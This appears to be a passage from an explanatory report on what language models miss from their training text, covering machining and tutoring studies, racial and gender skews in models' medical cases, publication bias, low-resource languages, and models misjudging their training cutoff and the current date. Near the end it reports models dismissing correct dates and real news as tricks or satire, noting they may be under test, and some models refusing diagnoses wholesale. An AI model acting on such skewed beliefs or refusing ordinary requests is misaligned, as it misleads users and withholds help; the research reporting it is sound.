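A larger test from November 2026 shows that the newest models can handle much of the geometry. *MillBill* (2026) used 100 parts from a public library of designs. Each system had to write milling machine instructions for each part, and a simulator calculated how much of the part's surface would end up within 0.1 mm of the design. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B wrote their own programs to work out the tool's movements. MillBill's own system combines Qwen with specialised software that calculates the movements and checks the results.

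| System | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Uncut block of metal | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% |
| MillBill's software without a language model | 97.0% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Astra and Claude, which had a budget of two dollars per part and no feedback from the simulator, while MillBill could revise its work up to twice. Also, a high percentage of correct surface doesn't mean most parts were usable, since a part with 94% of its surface correct may still be scrap.

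All the systems received exact 3D models of the parts, so the test avoided the visual errors that ruined most plans for the brass part. GPT-6 Astra and Claude still made spatial errors, mainly when they had to approach a part from the side.

The test provides very little evidence about workshop know-how. The simulator doesn't check whether anything can hold the part, and it ignores bending, vibration and tool wear, so a plan could clamp the brass part over the hole, or press on it until it bowed, without losing marks. The language model also added only 0.4 percentage points to what MillBill's software achieved alone. Most of the process knowledge was in a standard plan that the software generated from rules people had written.

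### What experts' records reveal

Experts who can't explain a skill still use it, and in some jobs their work leaves a written record. Customer support is a good example because most of the work is conversation with customers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

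One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, since those agents would gain little from advice they already followed. The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work*, which reported a 34% improvement for novice and low-skilled agents, called the evidence for this explanation "suggestive". Novices could also have benefited from easier access to product information or from more fluent English, and the overall gain doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

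Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems. Each agent seldom sees such a problem, but together the agents have handled it often enough for a model to learn from their records. For the rarest problems, even their combined records would contain few examples.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model can turn experts' work into advice that other people can use. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 conversations from online maths tutoring for young children. Each conversation ended in a pupil's mistake and came with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o then wrote a guide to how the experts respond. The researchers compared this guide with a three-step one that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

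People who had never tutored maths then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care. The table shows how far their scores fell below the experts' scores.

| Guide | Points below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 0.48 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations | −0.09 |

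The negative number means that novices with the last guide scored slightly above the experts. The guide's advantage over the interviews came from more caring replies, with no clear difference in usefulness. One step in the guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try".

Experts could easily have put that advice into words, and the interview guide did include encouragement, though only as one of many options. The knowledge GPT-4o recovered was therefore at least partly relational, and the experts or their interviewers hadn't thought to emphasise it. Recovering it is useful, but it is weak evidence that models can recover skills nobody could describe.

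There are also reasons to be cautious about the scores. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, their average ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on care (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. When GPT-4o wrote the replies in a separate experiment, general tips from a college website led to about the same overall scores as the guide from the conversations, but the guide led to higher scores on usefulness.

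Cho and colleagues repeated that experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and got similar results for GPT-4o's own replies. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, wrote guides that worked less well than the one from the interviews, so a model apparently has to be fairly capable to learn much from such records.

### Asking experts and recording them

Where no written record exists, a company can try to create one. As with image captions, people may supply what they normally leave out if someone asks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an AI interviewer that asks one employee after another what the columns in a company's data table mean. It recovered the complete description in 94.9% of 864 trials. But language models played the employees, and each fact was already in words before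 the interview began. The trials show that the interviewer can find the right person to ask, but not that it can get a machinist to explain a feel for brass.

Experts can also teach by giving examples of their judgement instead of explaining it. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes how the investment firm Bridgewater wanted models to pick out relevant information from news and financial documents. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about 50% of the time, and better instructions didn't help. The firm then further trained a smaller model with its own experts and data, after which it was right about 85% of the time.

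This is the largest measured gain from recording expert judgement among these examples, and it fits the idea that experts know more than they can put into instructions. But it comes from a company's account of its own project. The figures don't show how often two Bridgewater experts would agree, so 85% could be close to the best possible score or well below it.

People's stated preferences can also differ from their choices. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compared two models that judge stories, one of which learned only the preferences that people can articulate. That model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the fuller model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers do not claim that this difference measures tacit knowledge.

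One proposal for teaching models manual skills is to pay workers to wear cameras on the job. A video could show how a machinist clamps a thin part, which you can't tell from the finished part or the drawing. It wouldn't show a difference of a thousandth of an inch, which a fingertip can feel, although other sensors might detect it.

Workers must also agree to any such recording. The Straits Times notes that they may fear training their replacements, and that their know-how gives them bargaining power as long as it stays in their heads. Some may still see an advantage in shaping the tools they will have to use. For example, Ford rehired veteran engineers partly to improve its automated quality systems.

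### Practising in simulators and learning from results

A model could also acquire know-how without an expert by trying things out, much as an apprentice does, and simulators make this easier. *MillBill* got 95.6% of the surface within tolerance with a single attempt at each stage of a job. Allowing a second attempt based on the simulator's results raised the figure to 97.2%, and a third raised it to 97.4%. The corrections applied to individual plans, and many were made by fixed rules, so the language model didn't learn anything lasting from them.

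Training a model on simulated results could produce lasting improvements, but only in what the simulator includes. MillBill's simulator would give the same score to one deep pass and to several light ones that ended in the same shape, because it doesn't simulate bending. Training on those scores would not favor the thick-bar method unless somebody first added bending and vibration to the simulator. Karvonen thinks that software can accurately simulate most operations on computer-controlled machines, but that many other manufacturing processes have no good simulation.

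Real results include everything a simulator leaves out, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning the trade, and says a single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands. Some results arrive too late to be much use for training. If a builder waterproofs a wall badly, the rot may not appear for years.

Workshops may already have many such results on their old hard drives, which Andy suspects hold a valuable collection of drawings, inspection records and machine programs. A model trained on these could learn which programs produced parts that passed inspection. But these programs mainly record how the tool moved. They may not show how the machinist held the part, which was one of the things Gemini got wrong.

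## What happens when some findings, places and languages go unpublished?

Many unwritten facts are easy to state, unlike a technique that a machinist may struggle to explain. Doctors leave out a patient's race when they expect readers to assume it, researchers don't write up experiments that failed, and people who speak a language every day may publish very little in it. All of this information could appear in a model's training text, and some of it already does.

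### Which patients does medical text mention?

Disease is a good place to check for gaps, because official statistics show who actually gets ill. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, did this for an older generation of models in three steps:

1. They searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, for 89 diseases and counted how often words for a racial or gender group appeared nearby.
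2. They measured how probable models found sentences saying that patients with a certain disease in America usually belong to a certain group.
3. They compared both rankings of the groups with official American figures, which were good enough for 15 of the diseases.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Models trained only on the Pile scored near zero against the official figures and usually somewhat higher against the counts of mentions. Other open models of the time, including Llama 3, did no better, with a median score of −0.05 and a highest score of 0.33.

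The result for race is weaker than it looks. The official figures were rates within each group, and Indigenous Americans often had the highest rate. But the test sentences were about who most patients are, and a large group can supply most of the patients even if its rate is lower. A model that chose "white" could be right about the sentence and still disagree with the ranking. Agreement was also near zero in the comparison between men and women, which mostly avoids this problem because the two groups are about the same size.

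Counting mentions of race is also difficult. In the Pile, white people were the group mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched a different collection for 18 diseases. Of the racial terms they found near those diseases, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the American population, and 38% to white people, who make up 58%. Neither search could reliably distinguish "white" or "black" as a race from the same words in phrases like "white blood cells".

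Hansen and colleagues found that only 8% of the disease mentions in their search had a racial term within the surrounding 100 words. They suggest that writers often treat white patients as the default and mention race mainly when a patient isn't white. That would be the same habit that leads people to mention a pencil's color when it's blue, and it would make Black patients look more common than they are.

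### GPT-4's typical patients

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short case descriptions for each of 18 diseases. One was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs and is more common in Black people and in women. GPT-4 described the patient as Black in 966 of the 1,000 sarcoidosis cases.

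Two 2025 studies used similar tests. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* covered two sizes of Llama 2, and *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* covered GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table combines the three studies and shows the percentage of patients who were women.

| Disease | Real patients | GPT-4 | Llama 2, smaller | Llama 2, larger |
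|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74 | 97 | 84 | 99 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 76 | 96 | 82 | 91 |
| Hypertension | 48 | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| Heart failure | about 50 | 10 | – | – |

A model that writes about the most typical patient every time could produce the results in the first two rows. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o can describe a distribution correctly without being able to sample from it. GPT-4 may therefore have been able to state that about a quarter of people with rheumatoid arthritis are men, even though it hardly ever wrote about one.

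That explanation doesn't work for hypertension and heart failure, which affect men and women about equally. The models' skew toward men must have another cause there, perhaps that doctors have written about men more often. In Hansen and colleagues' text, 56% of the gender terms near diseases were male. GPT-4's figure for heart failure was 90%, so if the text is the source, the model greatly amplified the imbalance.

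Hansen and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes exaggerated racial patterns in text and sometimes contradicted them. Text mentioned Hispanic people near mentions of tuberculosis less often than their share of cases would suggest, but GPT-4 wrote about Hispanic patients too often. A model might link Hispanic people to tuberculosis indirectly, for example through poverty, and a count of nearby words would miss that link.

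Instructions didn't solve the problem. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups, the patient cases it wrote hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it included too many women and Black patients for every disease.

The patient's race or gender could also affect GPT-4's diagnoses. Zack and colleagues changed only those details in 19 teaching cases. In seven cases, the change significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case involved a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men and 32 of 50 Hispanic men. For the other Black and Hispanic men, it ranked gonorrhoea first.

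Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. This is compatible with the results of Zack and colleagues, who didn't find that GPT-4 was consistently worse for any one group either. Race can change the answer in particular cases without changing average accuracy.

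### Have newer models improved?

The retests gave mixed results. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o wrote about too many men for 73% of the heart and circulatory conditions, compared with 93% for GPT-4, and the excess was smaller. But Docking, Li and colleagues found no improvement when they repeated Zack and colleagues' test with two models that reason before they answer (*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026).

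| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases with at least one racial group more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients, in percentage points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so differences in the prompts could explain some of the change. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. It justified the choice of patient with phrases like "more prevalent in" but never included a figure. Such reasoning could strengthen stereotypes by leading the model to choose the same sort of patient each time.

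Chinese models show such patterns too, so American text isn't their only source. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models against China's national statistics. Some 79% of the hypertension patients that Baidu's Ernie described were male, compared with 42% in reality, and the models generally overrepresented people with high incomes and a good education.

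*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested newer models more extremely. The prompt claimed that a medical image was attached, but there was none, so the only information about the patient was age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis for 77% of 32-year-old Black patients from a nonexistent chest X-ray. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, in 94% of its answers about a 65-year-old white man's mole, but refused every time when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead of "mole". Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to diagnose.

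Vohra points out that real differences in disease rates could explain these choices, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Those differences could justify the direction of the guesses but not how often the models made them, because sarcoidosis is uncommon in every group and the most likely finding on a 32-year-old's chest X-ray is probably that nothing is wrong.

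### How a wrong base rate changes a diagnosis

A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population before anyone looks at the particular case. Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with evidence:

P(illness given sign) = P(sign given illness) × P(illness) / P(sign)

In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, 18.2% of simulated patients scored high enough on a depression questionnaire to need treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. For an example using these two base rates, suppose that 80% of people above that threshold and 20% of everyone else sleep badly. The table applies these invented sleep percentages to 1,000 people.

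| | Real base rate | Simulated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People above the threshold | 75 | 182 |
| Above the threshold and sleeping badly | 60 | 146 |
| Below the threshold and sleeping badly | 185 | 164 |
| Chance that a bad sleeper is above the threshold | 60/245 = 24% | 146/310 = 47% |

The patient and symptom are the same in both columns, but the chance of depression nearly doubles. A doctor might watch and wait at 24% and start treatment at 47%.

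A wrong base rate matters most when the symptoms are vague, because strong evidence reduces the harm. If a sign were 100 times as common among people above the threshold as among others, the two answers would be 89% and 96%, and a doctor would probably do the same thing in either case.

The 18.2% figure somewhat overstates the models' error. The simulation used equal numbers of people from each demographic group, so half of the patients were transgender, compared with under 1% of adults. But the models' scores were too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points out of 24, in every group the study could compare with national data.

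Underestimating a base rate can be worse than overestimating one. Only 2.6% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 made up were men, compared with 26% of real patients. A medical student who practised on these cases and took them as a fair sample would underestimate how common the disease is in men by a factor of ten, but overestimate how common it is in women by only about a third. The error would mostly affect patients who don't fit the stereotype.

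It's less clear that a model makes this mistake when it diagnoses someone. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) argues that general-purpose models learn stereotyped stories about patients rather than doing Bayesian calculations with population statistics. If so, Bayes' rule shows how a wrong base rate would mislead a careful reasoner, but a model's actual errors may be less regular.

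### Experiments that stay in the drawer

Scientists are more likely to publish an experiment that found an effect than one that found nothing. They call this the file-drawer problem, after the place where unpublished results are kept. A model trained on published papers should therefore overestimate how often new experiments will find an effect.

Suppose researchers test 100 drugs, 40 of which work, and publish 95% of the successes and half of the failures. The published record then contains 38 successes and 30 failures. A model that learned only from those reports would estimate that 56% of similar drugs work, when the true figure is 40%. The estimate is too high because successes are reported more often than failures, just as a plane crash is more likely to be reported than a car crash.

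*Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a related quantity, the "null result gap", as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the work. In its example, the gap is 56 percentage points (92% minus 36%). Unpublished failures are only one cause. Small studies and flexible analysis also put false positives into the literature, and journals may be slow to retract them. Publishing every failed experiment would help, but many of the published successes would still be wrong.

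A model could correct for some of this, because the literature also includes papers about publication bias and reviews that estimate how often drugs fail at each stage of testing. Researchers have to test whether models use that information.

### Do models expect experiments to work?

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a direct test in which researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, give a model only what was known when each trial began, and compare its forecasts with the results. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but it doesn't report running the experiment.

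*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which examines models' forecasts of whether cancer trials will be completed, explains why existing research can't settle the question. Its authors knew of no study of trial outcomes that had checked whether models' stated probabilities were accurate on average. They also knew of none that had tested whether the models recognised the trials and so might be remembering the outcomes rather than forecasting them.

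Researchers have also had models play the participants in psychology experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main published effects. The effects were often larger than those in people, and GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

Publication bias could explain both problems, but so could a lack of variety among simulated people. Researchers usually judge an effect's size relative to how much people differ from each other, and simulated people tend to differ less than real ones. The same average difference would then look larger and be more likely to count as significant, even if the model had learned from a complete record of experiments.

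Some results are hard to explain if models simply predict that every experiment will work. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) found that simulated participants reproduced large published effects more often than small ones, so their answers contained some information about effect size. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), 11 models took part in nine experiments about business decisions. One of the smaller Qwen models failed to reproduce six of the results, and nearly every model failed to reproduce at least one.

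The evidence about the ideas that models propose is stronger. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. They looked for null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect will be absent. The preprints' authors had proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did.

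Bao and colleagues suggest the file drawer as one possible cause. They also considered whether later training had made the models too agreeable, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more nulls. Giving the models web search didn't help much. A simpler explanation is that models tend to give the most likely kind of answer. When fewer than one paper in a hundred proposes a null, a model could almost always leave nulls out, even if its training text were complete.

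Proposing a hypothesis is different from estimating whether it's true, but models also tended not to give low ratings. When Bao and colleagues had models rate hypotheses, most scores fell in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ideas much lower scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

*OptimismBench*, whose questions aren't about experiments, found that of 16 models, all but Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet leaned towards optimism. Later training reduced this bias in all five pairs of Qwen models the researchers compared but made all four Llama pairs more optimistic.

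### Everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties

Publication is also uneven between languages. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the older PIQA test of physical common sense to 141 languages and dialects. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked the questions, which come in two sets:

- The local set has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties. Native speakers wrote them, and about 60% involve things like local dishes, customs or sayings. Each question has two possible answers.
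- The translated set has about 100 questions that depend as little as possible on culture. They are the same in all 131 varieties, and each has four possible answers.

Some commercial models averaged above 90% in both sets. But on the translated questions, even the best model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. The table shows the highest score any model got in some of the languages where models did badly.

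| Language | Translated questions (guessing: 25%) | Local questions (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 37% | 75% |
| Isoko (Nigeria) | 60% | 96% |
| Lingala (Congo) | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95% | 76% |
| Burushaski (Pakistan) | – | 59% |

In Ekpeye, the best model did only slightly better than guessing on the translated questions. Guessing scores higher on the local questions than on the translated ones, so scores of 65% on the local set and 33% on the translated set don't show that models know more about Ekpeye customs than about basic physics. Different people wrote the local questions for each language, so their difficulty also varies between languages.

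The models answered over 90% of the translated questions in Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, so their lower scores on local questions probably reflect missing local knowledge rather than difficulty with the languages.

### Unwritten, uncollected or out of reach

A model can fail a question in a smaller language for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

1. Nobody has written the fact down.
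2. Someone has written it down, but the text never entered the training collection.
3. The model learned the fact in one language and can't use it in another.

Models' difficulty with a language explains much of the gap on the translated questions. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, averaged 91% in languages with plenty of digital text and 75% in those with little. The questions were the same, so the model must have known most of the facts already. Gemini's draft translations show how poorly models handle some of these languages. Native speakers had to change about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye.

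In another example, from Chen and colleagues' work on disease, Llama and Mistral models tended to associate diseases with women when the test sentences were in Chinese and with men when they were in French. Both sets of sentences were about patients in America, so at least one set of answers had to be wrong.

A researcher could ask each local question again in English. A correct answer would suggest that the model has the fact but can't use it in the local language. *Global PIQA* provides English versions for 126 of the 136 varieties. The comparison would need care, because translation can change a question. For instance, at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve", and Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west.

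If the model fails in both languages, someone has to check whether the fact is written down anywhere. The sources of the questions can help with this. Of the 146 groups that contributed, 29 drew on websites, recipe blogs, how-to books and similar material, so text about those subjects exists. Another group spent a month adapting things that family and friends had said. If models did much better on questions with a written source, that would suggest missing text was the problem.

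A language can have many speakers and still be short of text. Deepak Varuvel Dennison's Aeon essay *Holes in the web* (2025) mentions Hindi and Swahili, which have hundreds of millions of speakers but are classed by computer scientists as "low-resource". Developers also exclude text that exists, as the Olmo team did when it kept only English pages. More varied collections could include that text, but not what people have only said aloud.

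### Knowledge that people pass on by talking

Dennison's essay is about this spoken knowledge and about traditions that people learn by practice. When doctors recommended surgery for his father's tumour, Dennison spent days researching online and found support for the operation. His parents worried that the surgery would affect his father's speech, and his father avoided it and relied on a herbal treatment instead.

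The story illustrates how one side of a disagreement can dominate the web, but one patient's experience isn't enough to establish whether a treatment works. Some local remedies may be useless or dangerous, and others may treat a particular complaint better than anything in the medical literature. If nobody has written a remedy down, a model can't repeat it and researchers elsewhere are unlikely to test it. A chatbot that recommends the hospital's treatment may be right, but if people who use the alternative don't publish, the lack of online support for it is poor evidence against it.

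*Global PIQA* doesn't measure this kind of knowledge well. It asked contributors, most of them language researchers, for things that an average native speaker would know. A model could answer all its questions about food and festivals without knowing which local soil makes bricks that crack, or which wild plant shows a farmer that the ground is too wet to sow. Testing for such knowledge would require asking experienced builders and farmers to write the questions, and checking their answers against what happens to the walls and crops.

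## What does a model misjudge about itself and the present?

A language model's training text can't include most facts about the model itself, because the model doesn't exist until after its training cutoff. Other rarely recorded facts, such as which of a village's wells turns salty, could be written down before a developer collects the text. People will publish the model's name, skills and weaknesses later, and those pages will go into the training text of its successors. A newer model will have the same gap, since its training text covers the older model but not the newer one.

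Laine, Chughtai and colleagues define situational awareness as a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This includes knowing that it is a language model and whether it is talking to a real user or taking a test. A developer can supply some of these facts through later training or in a system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. Otherwise, the model has to rely on what people wrote about other AI systems, most of them older and weaker.

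Models also tend to get the date wrong, mostly in the same direction, even though people constantly write it down.

### Why the last months before the cutoff look thin

People keep writing about a month's events for years after it ends. In an invented example, they publish 1,000 pages about each month during that month and 100 more in each of the next 36 months, for a total of 4,600. The table shows how many of a month's 4,600 pages exist when a developer stops collecting training data at the end of December 2025.

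| Month | Pages so far | Share of the eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 4,600 | 100% |
| December 2023 | 3,400 | 74% |
| December 2024 | 2,200 | 48% |
| June 2025 | 1,600 | 35% |
| December 2025 | 1,000 | 22% |

An error about the date could then arise in four steps:

1. The model reads less than a quarter of what people will eventually write about December 2025.
2. It learns much less about that month than about earlier ones.
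3. When someone asks for its cutoff, it names a time it knows well, such as early 2025.
4. It also treats its cutoff as the present, although people will use it for months or years afterwards.

The fourth step can add more than a year. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists a gap between cutoff and release of under five months for GPT-5.5, but about 16 months for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a cutoff of January 2025 and came out in May 2026.

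In principle, a model could correct for this. Little is written about any month at first, so finding little about late 2025 in the training data is a reason to think that the data ends around then or later, and that the conversation is taking place later still.

### Old pages in new collections

Training text can also be older than a model's reported cutoff suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff that a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. To find the effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's versions each model assigned the highest probability.

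RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training text, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that text were versions from before 2023. These older versions came from web crawls, which pick up old pages along with new ones, and the programs that remove duplicates had missed many near-copies.

The models trained on the Pile matched its official March 2020 copy of Wikipedia almost exactly. The Pile had fewer crawled pages and included that copy three times. Developers can therefore reduce this problem by repeating the newest version of a source, but only for sources they know to be out of date.

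A model can also know the newer answer and still give the older one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched those for 2019 best. The researchers trained it further on the recent-year answers to 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes get right. On new questions, its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%. The extra training can't have taught it those answers, so it must already have known many of them.

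Neither study directly tests whether recent months seem thinly covered because people haven't finished writing about them. Zhao and colleagues only speculate that recent years are less well covered. Old copies of pages could produce much the same pattern.

### Which date do models give?

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their training cutoffs. Of the 23 models whose developers had published a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the published one and the other six gave the same date.

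Thin knowledge of recent months can't fully explain why a model places its own cutoff too early. The researchers also asked 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024, which matches its official cutoff of November 2024, but it estimated its cutoff as autumn 2023.

Some models may be repeating cutoff dates from older models' answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has an official cutoff of July 2024 but gave its cutoff as September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Many people have posted ChatGPT's answers online, so a later model could easily have learned that date as the usual answer. Pęzik and colleagues instead suggest overcautious training or poor self-assessment as the cause, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

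Claude Sonnet 4's scores fit the idea of thinning better. On the news questions, it averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. But scores for at least ten other models, several from other developers, also fell for events in the second half of February 2023, so the cause is probably shared, such as harder questions or a change in what crawlers could collect. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) notes that more websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT became popular.

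A model's answer about the current year depends heavily on how one asks. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two main methods. The first had models complete phrases such as "The year is". The second gave them "In 2019 there", "In 2020 there" and so on, and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely to come next than "was" or "were". The table shows results for two sizes of OLMo 2, which has a cutoff of December 2023.

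| Source of the year | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Year that follows "In" most often in the final pretraining text | 2010 | 2010 |
| "The year is" and similar phrases, after pretraining | 2011 | 2016 |
| Verb tense, after pretraining | 2023 | 2024 |
| Stated year, after training on example conversations | 2023 | 2023 |

Verb tense probably works better because it compares sentences about the same year, so differences in how much people write about each year mostly cancel out, as with comparing broken left and right arms.

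The tense method still tends to date the cutoff too early. Across 13 base models, its estimate was too early for eight, exact for four and too late for one, with an average error of about ten months. This could be because people had not finished writing about recent years when the training data ended. By December 2023, they had had only a year to look back on 2022, so "in 2022 there will be" may still have been more common than "in 2022 there was".

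Counts of verb tenses in the text from OLMo 2's first stage of pretraining put the present at 2020 or 2017, depending on the method. The models trained on that text put it at 2021 and 2022, somewhat closer to the training-data cutoff, so in this case they partly corrected the distortion in the text.

The models did much worse with facts that change. When asked questions about 18 recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, the two OLMo 2 models after pretraining gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but outdated answer 81% of the time, and an invented answer the rest of the time. Pages that called the Rio Olympics the most recent were correct when they were written, but a model trains on old and new pages together, and the older answers have had longer to accumulate.

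### Real news treated as fiction

Guessing too early a date is a bigger problem when it leads a model to reject correct information. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison about Google's image model Nano Banana. The model's documented cutoff was June 2025, but when Willison asked about events in December 2024, it replied that this date was in the future.

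Two months later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 without an internet connection and told it the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model accused Karpathy of trickery until it had access to live information, then apologised. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes showing the model a dated picture from a security camera. The model insisted the year was wrong, and the user eventually convinced it that the picture came from the future.

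Models can misjudge the present even when they have search results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before its answers. The model had the correct date and found real news stories, but it called the stories simulated or satirical. When it read that JD Vance was vice-president, it wrote, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted effort.

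Recent models often write that someone may be testing them, as Gemini did here. One hypothesis is that they learned to expect this from the large amount of published text about AI tests.

These examples come from individual users and involve one developer's models, so they don't show how common the problem is. Disbelief is sometimes reasonable, because a model that accepted any date and any news story would be easy to fool, and people ask models to play along with invented futures.

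### How well can developers correct the date?

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. Bashmatica's *Your Agent Says It's Monday, Your Calendar Knows It's Thursday* notes that Anthropic does this in its own Claude apps but not in its API, so other companies that build products with the API have to add the date themselves.

van Adrichem and colleagues tested this remedy by telling models that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The smaller OLMo 2 then stated the right year about half of the time. After training on examples whose system prompt gave the year, it was right 94.6% of the time. Larger models didn't always need such training. Three Qwen3.5 models were right every time, but the largest Gemma 3 model was right for only 30% of the years.

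Verb tense hardly responded to the stated year. In the specially trained OLMo 2, it matched in only 1.7% of cases, or about six of the 351 years. When the prompt gave the year as 2041, tense still pointed to 2024, so the model might write "In 2030 there will be". Tense always pointed to some year between 2019 and 2030, and it did match when the prompt gave 2029. Developers usually need to move the date forward by only a year or two, so the 1.7% figure probably makes the remedy look worse than it is for ordinary use.

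The two kinds of answer seem to depend on different parts of a model. When the researchers edited the model's internal numbers to change its tense, the year implied by the tense came within six years of the target in all eight tests, but the year the model stated barely changed. When they instead trained the model on example conversations with every year moved forward by 200, it stated that the year was 2223, but its tense still implied 2022.

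Later training can also make a model more careful about what it doesn't know. After training on example conversations, the OLMo 2 models declined to answer 54% of the questions about recurring events. However, removing bad examples from this kind of training may not remove an unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tested Gemini on 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, reports that such filtering often works "surprisingly poorly".

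Web search gives a model facts missing from its training data, but the model has to recognise that it needs them. A model that assumes it is still 2024 has no obvious reason to look up who is president.

### Can models predict whether they will succeed?

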